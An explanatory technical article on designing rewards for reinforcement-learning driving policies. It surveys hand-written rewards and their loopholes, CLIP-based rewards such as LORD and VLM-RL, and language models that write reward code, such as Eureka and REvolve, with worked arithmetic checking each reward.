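# Large pretrained models as reward designers for safe autonomous driving

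## How a driving policy learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy acts, a rule called the reward function gives it a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its total score in the long run. A simulated car can learn to follow traffic or change lanes this way without copying recordings of human drivers. But someone has to supply the reward function, and nobody has written a complete formula for safe driving. The formulas engineers write by hand have well-known faults.

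Since about 2023, researchers have tried using large pretrained models to design rewards. These are networks that have already learned from huge collections of text or images before being applied to driving. A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text, including code, so it can write a reward function. A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text, so it can score how well a picture of the road matches a sentence. *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simulated car a higher reward the less its situation resembles the sentence "a collision is happening". *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a crash, and rewards the car for matching the first more closely than the second.

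### State, action, reward and return

A simulated drive advances in discrete time steps. The state is everything in the simulated world that affects what happens next, such as the position, speed and heading of every vehicle. The observation is the part of the state that the car receives, such as a camera image or a list of the nearest vehicles. An action is something the car can do in response. The policy, written π, maps an observation to an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability and sampling one. The simulator then moves to the next state, and the reward function returns a number.

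One example is the default reward function in highway-env, a simple open-source highway simulator published by the Farama Foundation. It adds up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, subtracts 1 for a collision, and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. Without a collision, driving at full speed in the rightmost lane earns 1 and driving slowly in the leftmost lane earns about 0.67.

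The reward function and the policy can use different information. In LORD, the policy receives a table of vehicle positions and speeds, while the reward comes from an image, a video clip or a written description of the same moment. Most systems that use large models take advantage of this.

A policy that chased only the next reward would drive badly, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole drive. Traffic varies from drive to drive, and so do the policy's own draws, which is why the quantity to maximise is an expectation:

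$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right)$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The choice of γ matters a good deal for safety. A reward sixty steps away keeps 55 per cent of its value when γ = 0.99 but only about 0.2 per cent when γ = 0.9, so at the lower setting a crash that far ahead has almost no effect on how the policy acts now.

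Under this formula, a reward function can penalise collisions without containing a term for them, because a crash cuts off everything the car would have earned afterwards. Suppose every step earns 1, γ is 0.99, and a drive lasts sixty steps unless the car crashes. A full drive then returns about 45, and a drive that ends in a crash after twenty steps returns about 18. The effect depends on the rewards being positive. If most steps earned a negative reward, a policy could raise its return by ending the drive early.

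### PPO, SAC and the replay buffer

No one can compute J exactly for a driving task, so training algorithms estimate it from sampled drives. Two of these algorithms recur in this literature.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, the algorithm that trains LORD's policies. PPO runs the current policy for a while, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, then gathers fresh data with the changed policy. It goes over each batch several times, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction away from its value when the batch was gathered. The fraction was 20 per cent in the best-scoring version. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with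 neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm of the same name, known as SAC. SAC adds a bonus to each reward for entropy, the randomness in the policy's choice of action, so that the policy keeps exploring. A weight α sets the size of the bonus. SAC also learns from old experience as well as new, so it needs less simulated driving. Huang and colleagues chose it for VLM-RL partly for that reason.

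The old experience is stored in a replay buffer as records, each holding a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The algorithm draws from these records at random. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the most recent million frames of video-game play in their buffer. Each record could be used in many updates, and random draws broke up the runs of nearly identical consecutive frames that make learning inefficient. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, trace the idea to Lin (1992) and add that replay allows rare experiences to be used more than once. Crashes become rare once a car drives fairly well, so replay lets the algorithm reuse the few that occur.

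A replay buffer also works well with a slow reward function, because the reward is one field in the stored record and a program can fill it in later. In Huang and colleagues' method, the buffer fills as the car drives, and at intervals a vision-language model scores a batch of stored images and overwrites their rewards.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

Most of these systems use CLIP as their vision-language model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length, so the two vectors can be compared.

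Radford and colleagues trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. They computed the similarity of every image in a batch with every text, about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others. In effect, the networks learn to pick the right caption for each image from 32,768 options, and the right image for each caption in the same way.

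The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image vector u and a text vector v,

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

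Real CLIP vectors contain many more numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the sentence "a collision is happening" has the vector (2, 1, 2) and a frame from the simulator has the vector (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length 3, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, so dividing 8 by 3 × 3 gives a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. Another frame with the vector (2, 2, −1), also of length 3, gives 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 and a similarity of 4/9, or 0.44. LORD uses one minus the similarity as its reward, so the reward is 0.11 for the frame that resembles a collision and 0.56 for the other. Doubling every number in a frame's vector would not change its similarity to the sentence, which depends only on the directions of the two vectors.

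CLIP is attractive for reward design because it can use a new sentence as a new category without further training. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand classes, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an established image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on. This result is encouraging for driving but is not direct evidence, because ImageNet classes are kinds of object and a collision is an event involving at least two objects.

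The multiple-choice training teaches CLIP to rank the right caption above the wrong ones. Adding the same amount to every similarity in a batch would leave the training loss unchanged. A similarity of 0.25 to "a collision is happening" therefore does not mean a 25 per cent chance of a collision, and it means little until it is compared with the similarities of ordinary frames to the same sentence.

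### Writing the reward or scoring the frames

A language model can write the reward function once, as program code. Training then runs the code at every step, as it would a formula written by an engineer, and the model is needed again only if someone wants a revision. For example, Huang and colleagues compared VLM-RL with a policy trained on the best reward function published for REvolve, a system in which a language model writes and rewrites reward code. They used the published code unchanged.

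Reward code runs fast, and a person can read it and object to it, but it needs variables to work on. Huang and colleagues complain that such methods often assume detailed knowledge of the surroundings, such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles, that a real car may lack. This seems to me too strict a demand on code that runs only during training, since a simulator has the position of every object.

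 CARLA, the urban simulator that Huang and colleagues use, gives the exact location of every moving object.

A vision-language model can instead score frames throughout training. It encodes the goal sentence once, then encodes each image and compares it with the sentence. Nobody has to define a collision in coordinates, but the method takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues train for a million steps, and each image they score must pass through a large network.

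With either approach, the finished policy can drive without the large model, because the reward is needed only during training. Ye and colleagues state that they use LORD only in training. By contrast, in DiLu, one of the systems they test against, a language model chooses every manoeuvre during the drive, and the car has to wait for each answer. Huang and colleagues list REvolve among the systems that suffer from this kind of delay, which seems inconsistent because they ran REvolve's reward as ordinary code.

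### highway-env and CARLA

The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page describes a straight road. By default, the road has four lanes and fifty other vehicles, and the policy makes one decision a second. The policy normally receives a table with one row per nearby vehicle. In an example from the foundation's *Observations* page, the controlled car is at 5.0 along the road and 4.0 across it, moving at 15 metres per second, and another vehicle is at 13.0 and 8.0, moving at 13.5. The foundation's *Actions* page lists five choices: one lane left, one lane right, faster, slower, or no change. Built-in controllers turn the choice into steering and throttle. An episode is one drive, which ends when the car crashes or reaches the time limit, 40 seconds by default.

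Ye and colleagues let the car choose among target speeds from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) to 40, so a policy in their experiments cannot avoid collisions by stopping.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presents a three-dimensional simulator of towns with junctions, traffic lights, pedestrians and changing weather. The simulator supplies camera images and measurements such as speed and position, and at each step the policy sets the steering, throttle and brake. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiment, an episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit something or ran out of time.

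In VLM-RL, the policy receives a bird's-eye-view image (a top-down picture showing the road, lane boundaries and traffic), the car's current steering, throttle and speed, and the next 15 points of its route. It returns two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one that ranges from full brake to full throttle. The episode ends if the car collides, strays more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. Otherwise, the car gets new routes until it has covered 3,000 metres.

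### Success, completion and collisions

Success rate is the share of test drives that succeed, but researchers define success differently. Dosovitskiy and colleagues count a drive as successful if the car reaches its goal within a time budget, while Ye and colleagues count it as successful if the car goes more than 30 time steps without a collision, wherever it ends up.

Route completion is the percentage of the planned route that the car covers. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public driving competition, defines it this way, and so do the VLM-RL tests, although Huang and colleagues also use the term for the number of routes a car finishes per episode in training. Collision rate is the percentage of episodes that contain a collision. Collision speed is the car's speed at impact, a rough measure of severity.

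A low collision rate means little without a figure for distance or route completion, since a car that hardly moves will rarely hit anything. Even a score that combines collisions and completion can reward a car for stopping early. The CARLA competition multiplies route completion by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. Suppose a car has covered half its route without an infraction, for a score of 0.5. If it would finish the route with a penalty factor of 0.4, its final score would be 0.4, so it does better to stop halfway. CARLA's organisers found that an earlier, exponential form of the penalty rewarded early stopping in this way, and they replaced it with a linear one.

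## Hand-written driving rewards and their faults

Most hand-written driving rewards are sums of several terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common terms. Huang and colleagues compared VLM-RL with four hand-written rewards, which they label TIRL, Chen-SAC, ASAP-RL and ChatScene.

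### The four baseline rewards

The simplest reward, TIRL, gives the car −1 for a collision and 0 at every other step. TIRL stands for Trustworthy Improvement Reinforcement Learning, a method that combines reinforcement learning with a rule-based driving algorithm, according to *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The TIRL baseline leaves out the rules, so its results are evidence about the reward, not the whole method.

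Chen-SAC is a weighted sum. The formula comes from *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020):

$$r = v - 0.1 - 200c - 10f - d - \left(5\alpha^2 + 0.2\,|\alpha|\,v^2\right)$$

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second. The value c is 1 when the car crashes, f is 1 when it exceeds 8 metres per second (29 km/h), and d is 1 when it leaves its lane; otherwise each is 0. The steering angle in radians is α, and the |α|v² term discourages sharp turns at speed. The constant −0.1 is there to keep the car from standing still.

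The ChatScene reward uses much the same terms, plus a small constant reward at each step. *ChatScene* (2024) is mainly about generating dangerous traffic scenes for testing. The ASAP-RL reward encourages forward progress, overtaking and reaching the destination, and it penalises hitting other vehicles or the kerb. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Parameterized Skills and Priors* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the rewards in its own tests as "simple and sparse" and presents a learning method designed to cope with that sparseness. Huang and colleagues instead paired the ASAP-RL reward with PPO.

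### Why a collision-only penalty favours standing still

Under the TIRL reward, no policy can have a return above 0. A parked car that nobody hits gets 0, the same as a flawless driver, so standing still is optimal.

Training makes the problem worse. If a policy crashes with probability q, and any crash happens at step k, its expected return is −qγᵏ. The policy can raise this return by crashing less often or later, and driving more slowly helps with both. Early in training, every policy that moves will sometimes crash, so the easiest improvement is to move less.

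Huang and colleagues' TIRL policy, trained with SAC, barely moved the car. It averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 21 centimetres per episode, with a collision in only 1.3 per cent of episodes. Ending episodes after 90 seconds below 1 km/h did not deter this behaviour, because the car could not have earned more than 0 by continuing.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also object, in *DriveVLM-RL*, that a policy with only a collision signal has to crash to learn what is dangerous. That rules out learning on real roads. The problem is less serious in a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time, but the policy still gets no signal from a near miss.

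*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) rewards progress because a planner might otherwise creep along to avoid crashing. A drive earns its rate of progress if it has no collision and −1 if it has one. The paper leaves out other terms because too many reward signals complicate training. Under this reward, standing still earns 0 and a complete, collision-free drive earns 1. But a policy that completes half its drives and crashes in the other half also averages 0, the same as a policy that never moves.

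### How a weighted sum lets speed pay for risk

In Chen-SAC, an episode lasts at most 500 steps of 0.1 seconds. At 8 metres per second on a straight road, each step earns 7.9 points and moves the car 0.8 metres. The 200-point crash penalty therefore cancels the reward from about 25 steps, or 20 metres of driving. A car that drives 16 metres at this speed and then crashes finishes with −42 points, which is more than the −50 it would get by standing still for the whole episode.

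These figures include the reward from every simulator step. Each action lasts four steps, so if the training program counts the reward only once per action, the penalty is worth about 80 metres.

A crash that ends the episode also stops the car from collecting later rewards, but higher speed can make up for this too. Ignoring discounting, a car that drives at 4 metres per second throughout and never crashes collects 1,950 points. At 8 metres per second, it collects 3,950 if it finishes without crashing and about 1,775 if it crashes halfway. The faster car has the higher average return as long as it crashes in fewer than 92 per cent of episodes.

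Driving fast without crashing earns the most, so training still pushes the policy to avoid collisions. The problem arises when the policy can avoid them only by slowing down, because slowing down loses so much reward. The reward can also favour speeding, because the speeding penalty is a flat 10 points per step. A car doing 20 metres per second would earn 9.9 points a step, more than it earns at the limit.

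In Huang and colleagues' tests, the Chen-SAC policy was the fastest but succeeded on only 8 per cent of routes. The ASAP-RL policy barely moved, so adding progress terms to a reward does not guarantee that a car will learn to drive.

### Knox's checks on published rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studies ten of them closely. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine for details.

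The first of their eight sanity checks is for unsafe reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as keeping to the lane centre, in addition to the outcomes that matter. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. The added terms can backfire. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policies unchanged, but of the ten rewards, eight were shaped, and none of the papers presenting those eight discussed such a guarantee.

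The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

One of the seven was the reward in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' original CARLA paper. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which is as much as it earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway gets 501 points, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

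The third check measures the risk tolerance of the two rewards that passed. It calculates the mix of successful drives and crashes whose average return equals that of staying parked, then converts the mix into kilometres per crash.

In LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, the car loses 0.1 points at each 0.1-second step and another 0.1 whenever it accelerates or brakes. It loses 1000(v² + 0.5) points for a collision at speed v. For their calculation, Knox and colleagues assume a 40-metre route, based on the size of the map, and use the system's reported averages of 29.6 seconds and 18.2 speed changes per drive.

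- A successful drive returns −31.4 points, of which 29.6 are for time and 1.8 for speed changes.
- A parked car returns −120, because it loses a point a second until the 120-second limit.
- A crash halfway, at the average speed of 1.35 metres per second, returns about −2,342.

If p is the share of drives that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

$$-120 = p\,(-31.4) + (1-p)(-2342)$$

which gives p = 0.962, or about 25 successful drives for each crash. Twenty-five drives of 40 metres, plus the 20 metres before the crash, come to 1.02 kilometres. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash, which does not fit their own formula, but their final figure of 1.02 kilometres is right.)

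The other reward, for crossing intersections with a blocked view, breaks even at 0.11 kilometres per crash. So LeTS-Drive's reward was the most cautious of the nine, yet a policy could still break even under it while crashing 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

These are break-even points, not the crash rates of trained cars, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. If LeTS-Drive's time limit were 60 seconds instead of 120, a parked car would lose only 60 points and the break-even point would rise to about 3.2 kilometres. That change is still far too small to close a 2,000-fold gap.

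The fourth check looks for loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones, perhaps because the designers had already tuned them away. The last four checks are only warnings about missing terms, redundant terms, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. All eight research groups that explained how they chose their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length the designers used.

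If designers raise the collision penalty, the car may stop moving again. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022), which extends the Chen-SAC formula, warns of this even for the penalty for leaving the lane, which tends to make the car wait for the episode to run out if it is excessive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well.

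Checking hand-written rewards also takes a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It calls manually verifying that a reward never encourages bad behaviour impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

### CaRL: a simple reward and far more training

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* that a hand-written reward can work well if it is simple and the policy gets enough training. They mainly compare their work with Roach, an earlier planner trained with PPO. Roach's reward scores how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and heading, all set by hand-written rules.

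This gives the policy plenty of guidance, but it also creates loopholes. A car stopped at a red light earns the full speed reward, because the desired speed there is zero. Some Roach policies therefore learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and earn the same reward at the next red.

Jaeger and colleagues' own reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \left(\prod p_t\right) - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car covers during step t. Each factor p_t corresponds to a rule, such as the speed limit, that the car may break in an emergency. The factor is 1 while the car complies and lower otherwise. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode, and T subtracts one further point for a collision or a red-light violation.

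A full route is worth 100 points however long it takes, and standing still earns nothing. Driving faster does not raise the total, whereas it does under Chen-SAC. Discounting still makes early progress worth more than late progress.

This reward would nevertheless fail Knox and colleagues' second check. A car that crashes halfway along the route gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a car early in training does not lose points for setting off. The deterrent to crashing is mostly the loss of points for the rest of the route.

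Knox and colleagues have another objection to rewarding each unit of progress equally. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but they would much rather use the second.

Which reward worked better depended on the size of PPO's mini-batches, the small groups of recorded steps it uses to update the policy. With 256 steps per mini-batch, policies trained on Roach's reward averaged 34 out of 100 on the CARLA competition's driving score, and those trained on the simple reward averaged 21. With 1,024 steps, the average fell to 2 for Roach's reward and rose to 38 for the simple reward. On many routes, the policies trained on Roach's reward had got stuck not driving at all, because a stationary car in its lane earns a high reward for position and heading.

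Larger mini-batches make it practical to run many simulators in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues trained their final CARLA policy on 300 million steps, which took a week on eight graphics processors. The policy scored 64, compared with 31 for a version trained on 10 million steps.

The test was longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long, with staged hazards. Roach scored 22 on it, and PlanT, a planner that learns by imitation, scored 62. CaRL collided with other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, so a reward that fails the parked-car check can still produce a policy that crashes much less than its rivals. PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, scored highest at 73, but it receives advance information about each hazard that a real car would not have.

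Jaeger and colleagues also trained a policy on 500 million steps in nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic. Each nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, so they added a small bonus for every step survived. The policy scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. Diffusion Planner, the best earlier planner that relied on learning alone, scored 89.6 and 82.7. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored higher than both, with 92.8 and 92.1.

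All of this took place in simulation, with exact information about the surrounding traffic and at speeds of up to 80 km/h. The policies could also train in the towns where they were tested. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that SAC would have more trouble than PPO with their reward, because SAC relies on step-by-step estimates of future reward and their reward gives few local hints. Huang and colleagues trained their baselines for one million steps each, several of them with SAC, so their comparison gives little evidence of how well a simple reward would do with PPO and 300 times as much training.

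## Eureka and REvolve: language models that write the reward as code

Researchers who tune a driving reward by trial and error write a formula, train a policy on it, watch the policy drive, then change the formula and repeat. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) handed most of these steps to GPT-4, then the leading language model. The paper is three years old, which is a long time in this field, and its experiments used simulated robots but no cars. Still, most later systems that write driving rewards as code are variations on Eureka.

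### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka needs three inputs from a person: a sentence describing the task, the source code of the simulated environment without any existing reward, and a fitness function. The model uses the source code to identify which variables are available. The fitness function scores the behaviour of a finished policy, for example by checking whether a robot hand has turned an object to the right angle.

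A fitness function usually gives too little guidance to train on directly, because it may return nothing but success or failure. The reward has to lead training towards policies with high fitness. If M is the environment, F is the fitness function and A_M(R) is the policy that training produces from reward R, the search looks for

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} F\big(A_M(R)\big)$$

F evaluates the policy rather than the reward program, so a badly written reward that happens to produce a good policy scores higher than a sensible one that does not.

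One round of the search goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the task and the code, and writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Each program returns its total and the value of every term in it.
2. PPO trains a separate policy on each program that runs.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the program behind the best one survives.
4. A script lists how the fitness score and each term of the surviving program changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this list a reward reflection.
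5. GPT-4 receives the program and the list, and writes 16 revised programs for the next round.

Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, each with five rounds, so they could try up to 400 programs on each task.

Sampling 16 programs at a time protects the search against bugs. If each program had a 70 per cent chance of failing to run, all 16 would fail only about 0.3 per cent of the time. In every environment, at least one program from the first round ran. Later rounds also help, since two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 programs sampled in a single round.

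The term-by-term list helps because a single fitness score doesn't show what went wrong. If one term hardly changed during training, the policy never learned to affect it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. In one revision of a robot hand's reward, GPT-4 raised a constant from 20 to 30, rewrote the distance term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

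Across 29 tasks and 10 kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the PPO settings suited their rewards. But Eureka chose its programs with the same fitness function that Ma and colleagues used for the final comparison. Each run could pick the highest-scoring of up to 80 programs, which is an advantage if the experts had tried fewer versions of their rewards.

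Another experiment shows that a fitness function can leave out qualities people care about. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic list with comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting runner and the one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, which was slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

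Applying this method to driving takes a lot of compute. Ma and colleagues used a robot simulator that runs on GPUs and can speed up training by up to a thousand times. Jaeger and colleagues' final CARLA policy took a week to train on eight GPUs. At that rate, a single Eureka run of 80 programs would take about a year and a half.

### Eureka's method on the highway

In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) limited computation by using highway-env and training each policy for only 20,000 steps. They started with GPT-4 and switched to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model at the time, because it was cheaper and produced better rewards.

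Their first prompt gives the model the role of an engineer with experience of autonomous driving. The task is to reach a high speed without hitting other vehicles, with some credit for keeping to the right. The prompt includes the simulator's source code without its reward function, and highlights the number of lanes and the traffic density. After each round of training, a second prompt contains results such as the collision rate and instructions to write a better program, which can be a complete redesign if the results are poor.

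Han and colleagues trained with DQN, which learns to predict the return from each available action, and used highway-env's default settings for it. The generated rewards did worse than highway-env's default reward in the first round but better after five rounds.

Han and colleagues tested the policies in three settings: three lanes at traffic density 1, three lanes at density 1.5, and four lanes at density 2. Each setting had 100 scenarios, and a drive succeeded if the car made 40 decisions without a collision. On average, the success rate was 22 per cent higher than with the default reward, though it is unclear whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

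The paper calls the default reward an expert's, which overstates the expertise behind a simple formula that comes with the simulator. A more serious problem is that the success rate ignores speed, although the prompt lists high speed as a goal. A reward that encourages slower driving could score higher in this comparison without teaching the car anything about avoiding other vehicles.

Han and colleagues give an example of a revision in which something similar happens. The revised program sums three terms, weighted 0.6 for not crashing, 0.2 for speed and 0.2 for keeping right. The speed term is at its maximum from 20 to 30 metres per second. The default reward is about 0.27 higher per step at 30 metres per second than at 20, so the revision removes the incentive to drive faster within that range.

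The revised program does little to strengthen the penalty for crashing. A car in the right-hand lane that crashes within the speed range still earns 0.4 for that step, compared with 0.33 for a crash at full speed under the default reward. The previous program was stricter because its reward was the smallest of the three terms, so a crash earned nothing.

This program was one step in a search and may not be the one that Han and colleagues tested. But if policies trained on similar rewards crash less often, slower driving is an obvious explanation. Average speeds would help settle this, but the comparison includes only success rates and the number of safe steps.

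### REvolve: people choose between drives

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) had people judge the drives because good driving is hard to reduce to a fitness function. They presented the system at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and tested it in AirSim, a 3D simulator for cars and drones. They also applied it to a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door.

In REvolve, a language model first writes a population of reward programs, and each program trains its own driving policy. People then watch pairs of drives, pick the one they prefer and describe what the car did well or badly. Their choices determine a fitness score for each policy, and the fittest programs become the parents of the next generation.

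In REvolve, the language model produces new programs in two ways. In mutation, it changes a single term in a parent program. In crossover, it combines the best terms from several parents. Eureka passes only one program to the next round, so if the runner-up had a better steering term, that term is lost. REvolve can keep both programs and merge them later.

One mutation from the driving experiments shows how a comment turns into code. The feedback praised the car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and handling of intersections, but criticised its steering as not smooth enough. The existing bonus for smooth steering was

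$$e^{-k\,(\sigma / 0.1)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of recent steering actions and k is an adjustable constant. The language model squared the ratio σ/0.1. With k = 1, the bonus for a small variation of 0.05 rises from 0.61 to 0.78, and the bonus for a large variation of 0.2 falls from 0.14 to 0.02. The car can now make minor corrections more cheaply, while swerving costs it nearly the whole bonus.

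The mutation prompt also includes the minimum, mean and maximum of each reward term during training, along with advice to rescale, rewrite or drop any term whose value barely changes. The automatic variant, REvolve Auto, uses the fitness scores and these statistics but no human comments.

The best driving reward had a fitness of 0.84 in REvolve and 0.81 in REvolve Auto. If both numbers are on the same scale, the human comments made little difference to the best result. Hazra and colleagues report that the REvolve policy had no collisions, and that it drove more smoothly, followed its lane better and handled turns at intersections better than the Eureka policy. REvolve also outperformed a reward designed by experts in two environments not used in the search, one with a different landscape and the other with more traffic.

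### What the evolved reward pays for

Shortened and with some variables renamed, the best driving reward from REvolve is:

```python
if collision:
    reward = -100
elif speed < 4.5:
    reward = -10
else:
    if 9.0 <= speed <= 10.5:
        s = 1 - abs(speed - 9.75) / 1.75
    else:
        s = -1
    reward = (2.0 * sigmoid(s / 0.5)
              + 1.0 * exp(-lane_offset / 0.1)
              + 0.5 * exp(-steering_std / 0.1))

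reward = clip(reward, -1, 1)
```

Speeds are in metres per second, so the preferred range is about 32 to 38 km/h. The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The other terms reward the car for staying near the lane centre and steering steadily.

The weights seem sensible on their own. They subtract 100 points for a collision and 10 for driving too slowly, and add at most a little over 3 for a good step. But the last line of the code limits the reward to between −1 and 1, so a collision and driving too slowly both receive −1.

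| What the car does in one step | Before the last line | Final reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collides | −100 | −1 |
| Drives below 4.5 m/s | −10 | −1 |
| 9.75 m/s, centred, steady steering | 3.3 | 1 |
| 9.75 m/s, one metre off centre, erratic steering | 1.8 | 1 |
| 15 m/s, centred, steady steering | 1.7 | 1 |
| 15 m/s, one metre off centre, erratic steering | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A collision therefore reduces the reward by no more than one slow step does. The lane and steering terms affect the final reward only outside the preferred speed range, because within it the speed term alone is at least 1.5. A car that is well centred and steers steadily can still get the full reward at any speed above that range.

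The reward prevents the standstill failure, because a parked car loses a point at every step. But if a collision ends the episode, a car that crashes immediately loses 1 point, while one that stays parked for 100 steps loses 100. The reward therefore badly fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car check. A car waiting behind stopped traffic also loses as many points at each step as it would for a crash.

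As under CaRL's reward, the main deterrent to crashing is losing future reward. A car stuck in a queue has much less future reward to lose than one moving at a good speed.

The clipping probably came from the prompt's suggestion to keep the total within a fixed range such as −1 to 1. The feedback would not have revealed the problem, because it lists the value of each term before clipping. The steering term could go up and down during training and look useful while the total stayed at 1.

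The best reward from REvolve Auto has similar faults. Its bonus for the distance to whatever is ahead reaches its maximum at 20 metres, and is the only term in either program that can respond to a vehicle before the car hits it. But the bonuses for speed, lane position, steady steering and distance can each reach 1, and the program again limits their sum to 1, so a car travelling at 9.75 metres per second can follow another vehicle at a distance of two metres and still earn the full reward.

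Its collision penalty also has the wrong sign. The term is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, which is a tiny bonus for crashing. The error has no effect because a later line sets the whole reward to −1 after a collision.

Hazra and colleagues argue that people can inspect rewards like these and adjust them to meet safety standards. The code is readable, and anyone who works through the arithmetic can find these faults. But the search did not remove them, because it selects programs by how the policies drive. The faults may matter more in a different simulator. When Huang and colleagues used these rewards as baselines in CARLA, the collision rates were 0.767 for REvolve and 0.930 for REvolve Auto.

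### Missing variables and missing dangers

A reward program can use only the variables that the simulator provides. In REvolve's driving task, these include the car's position and speed, its recent steering, its distance from the lane centre, the distance ahead and whether it has collided. The prompt forbids the language model from inventing other inputs, because a program that used them would not run. If a rater complains that the car ran a red light, the language model can't add a penalty for that, because it has no traffic-light variable to use.

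Distance ahead is also a limited measure of danger. A car 10 metres behind another vehicle will hit it in 2 seconds if it is closing at 5 metres per second and neither changes speed, but it is in no such danger if the other vehicle is pulling away. Distinguishing these cases requires the other vehicle's speed.

Engineers can fix this in a simulator by exposing more variables, provided they think of them in advance. A danger missing from the fitness function is harder to notice. Suppose one reward produces a policy that stops at red lights, and another produces one that drives through them whenever the junction is empty. If the fitness function counts only collisions and finishing times, the second policy wins, and its reward becomes the parent of the next generation. Further rounds of search will tend to make this worse, since they select for whatever raises the score.

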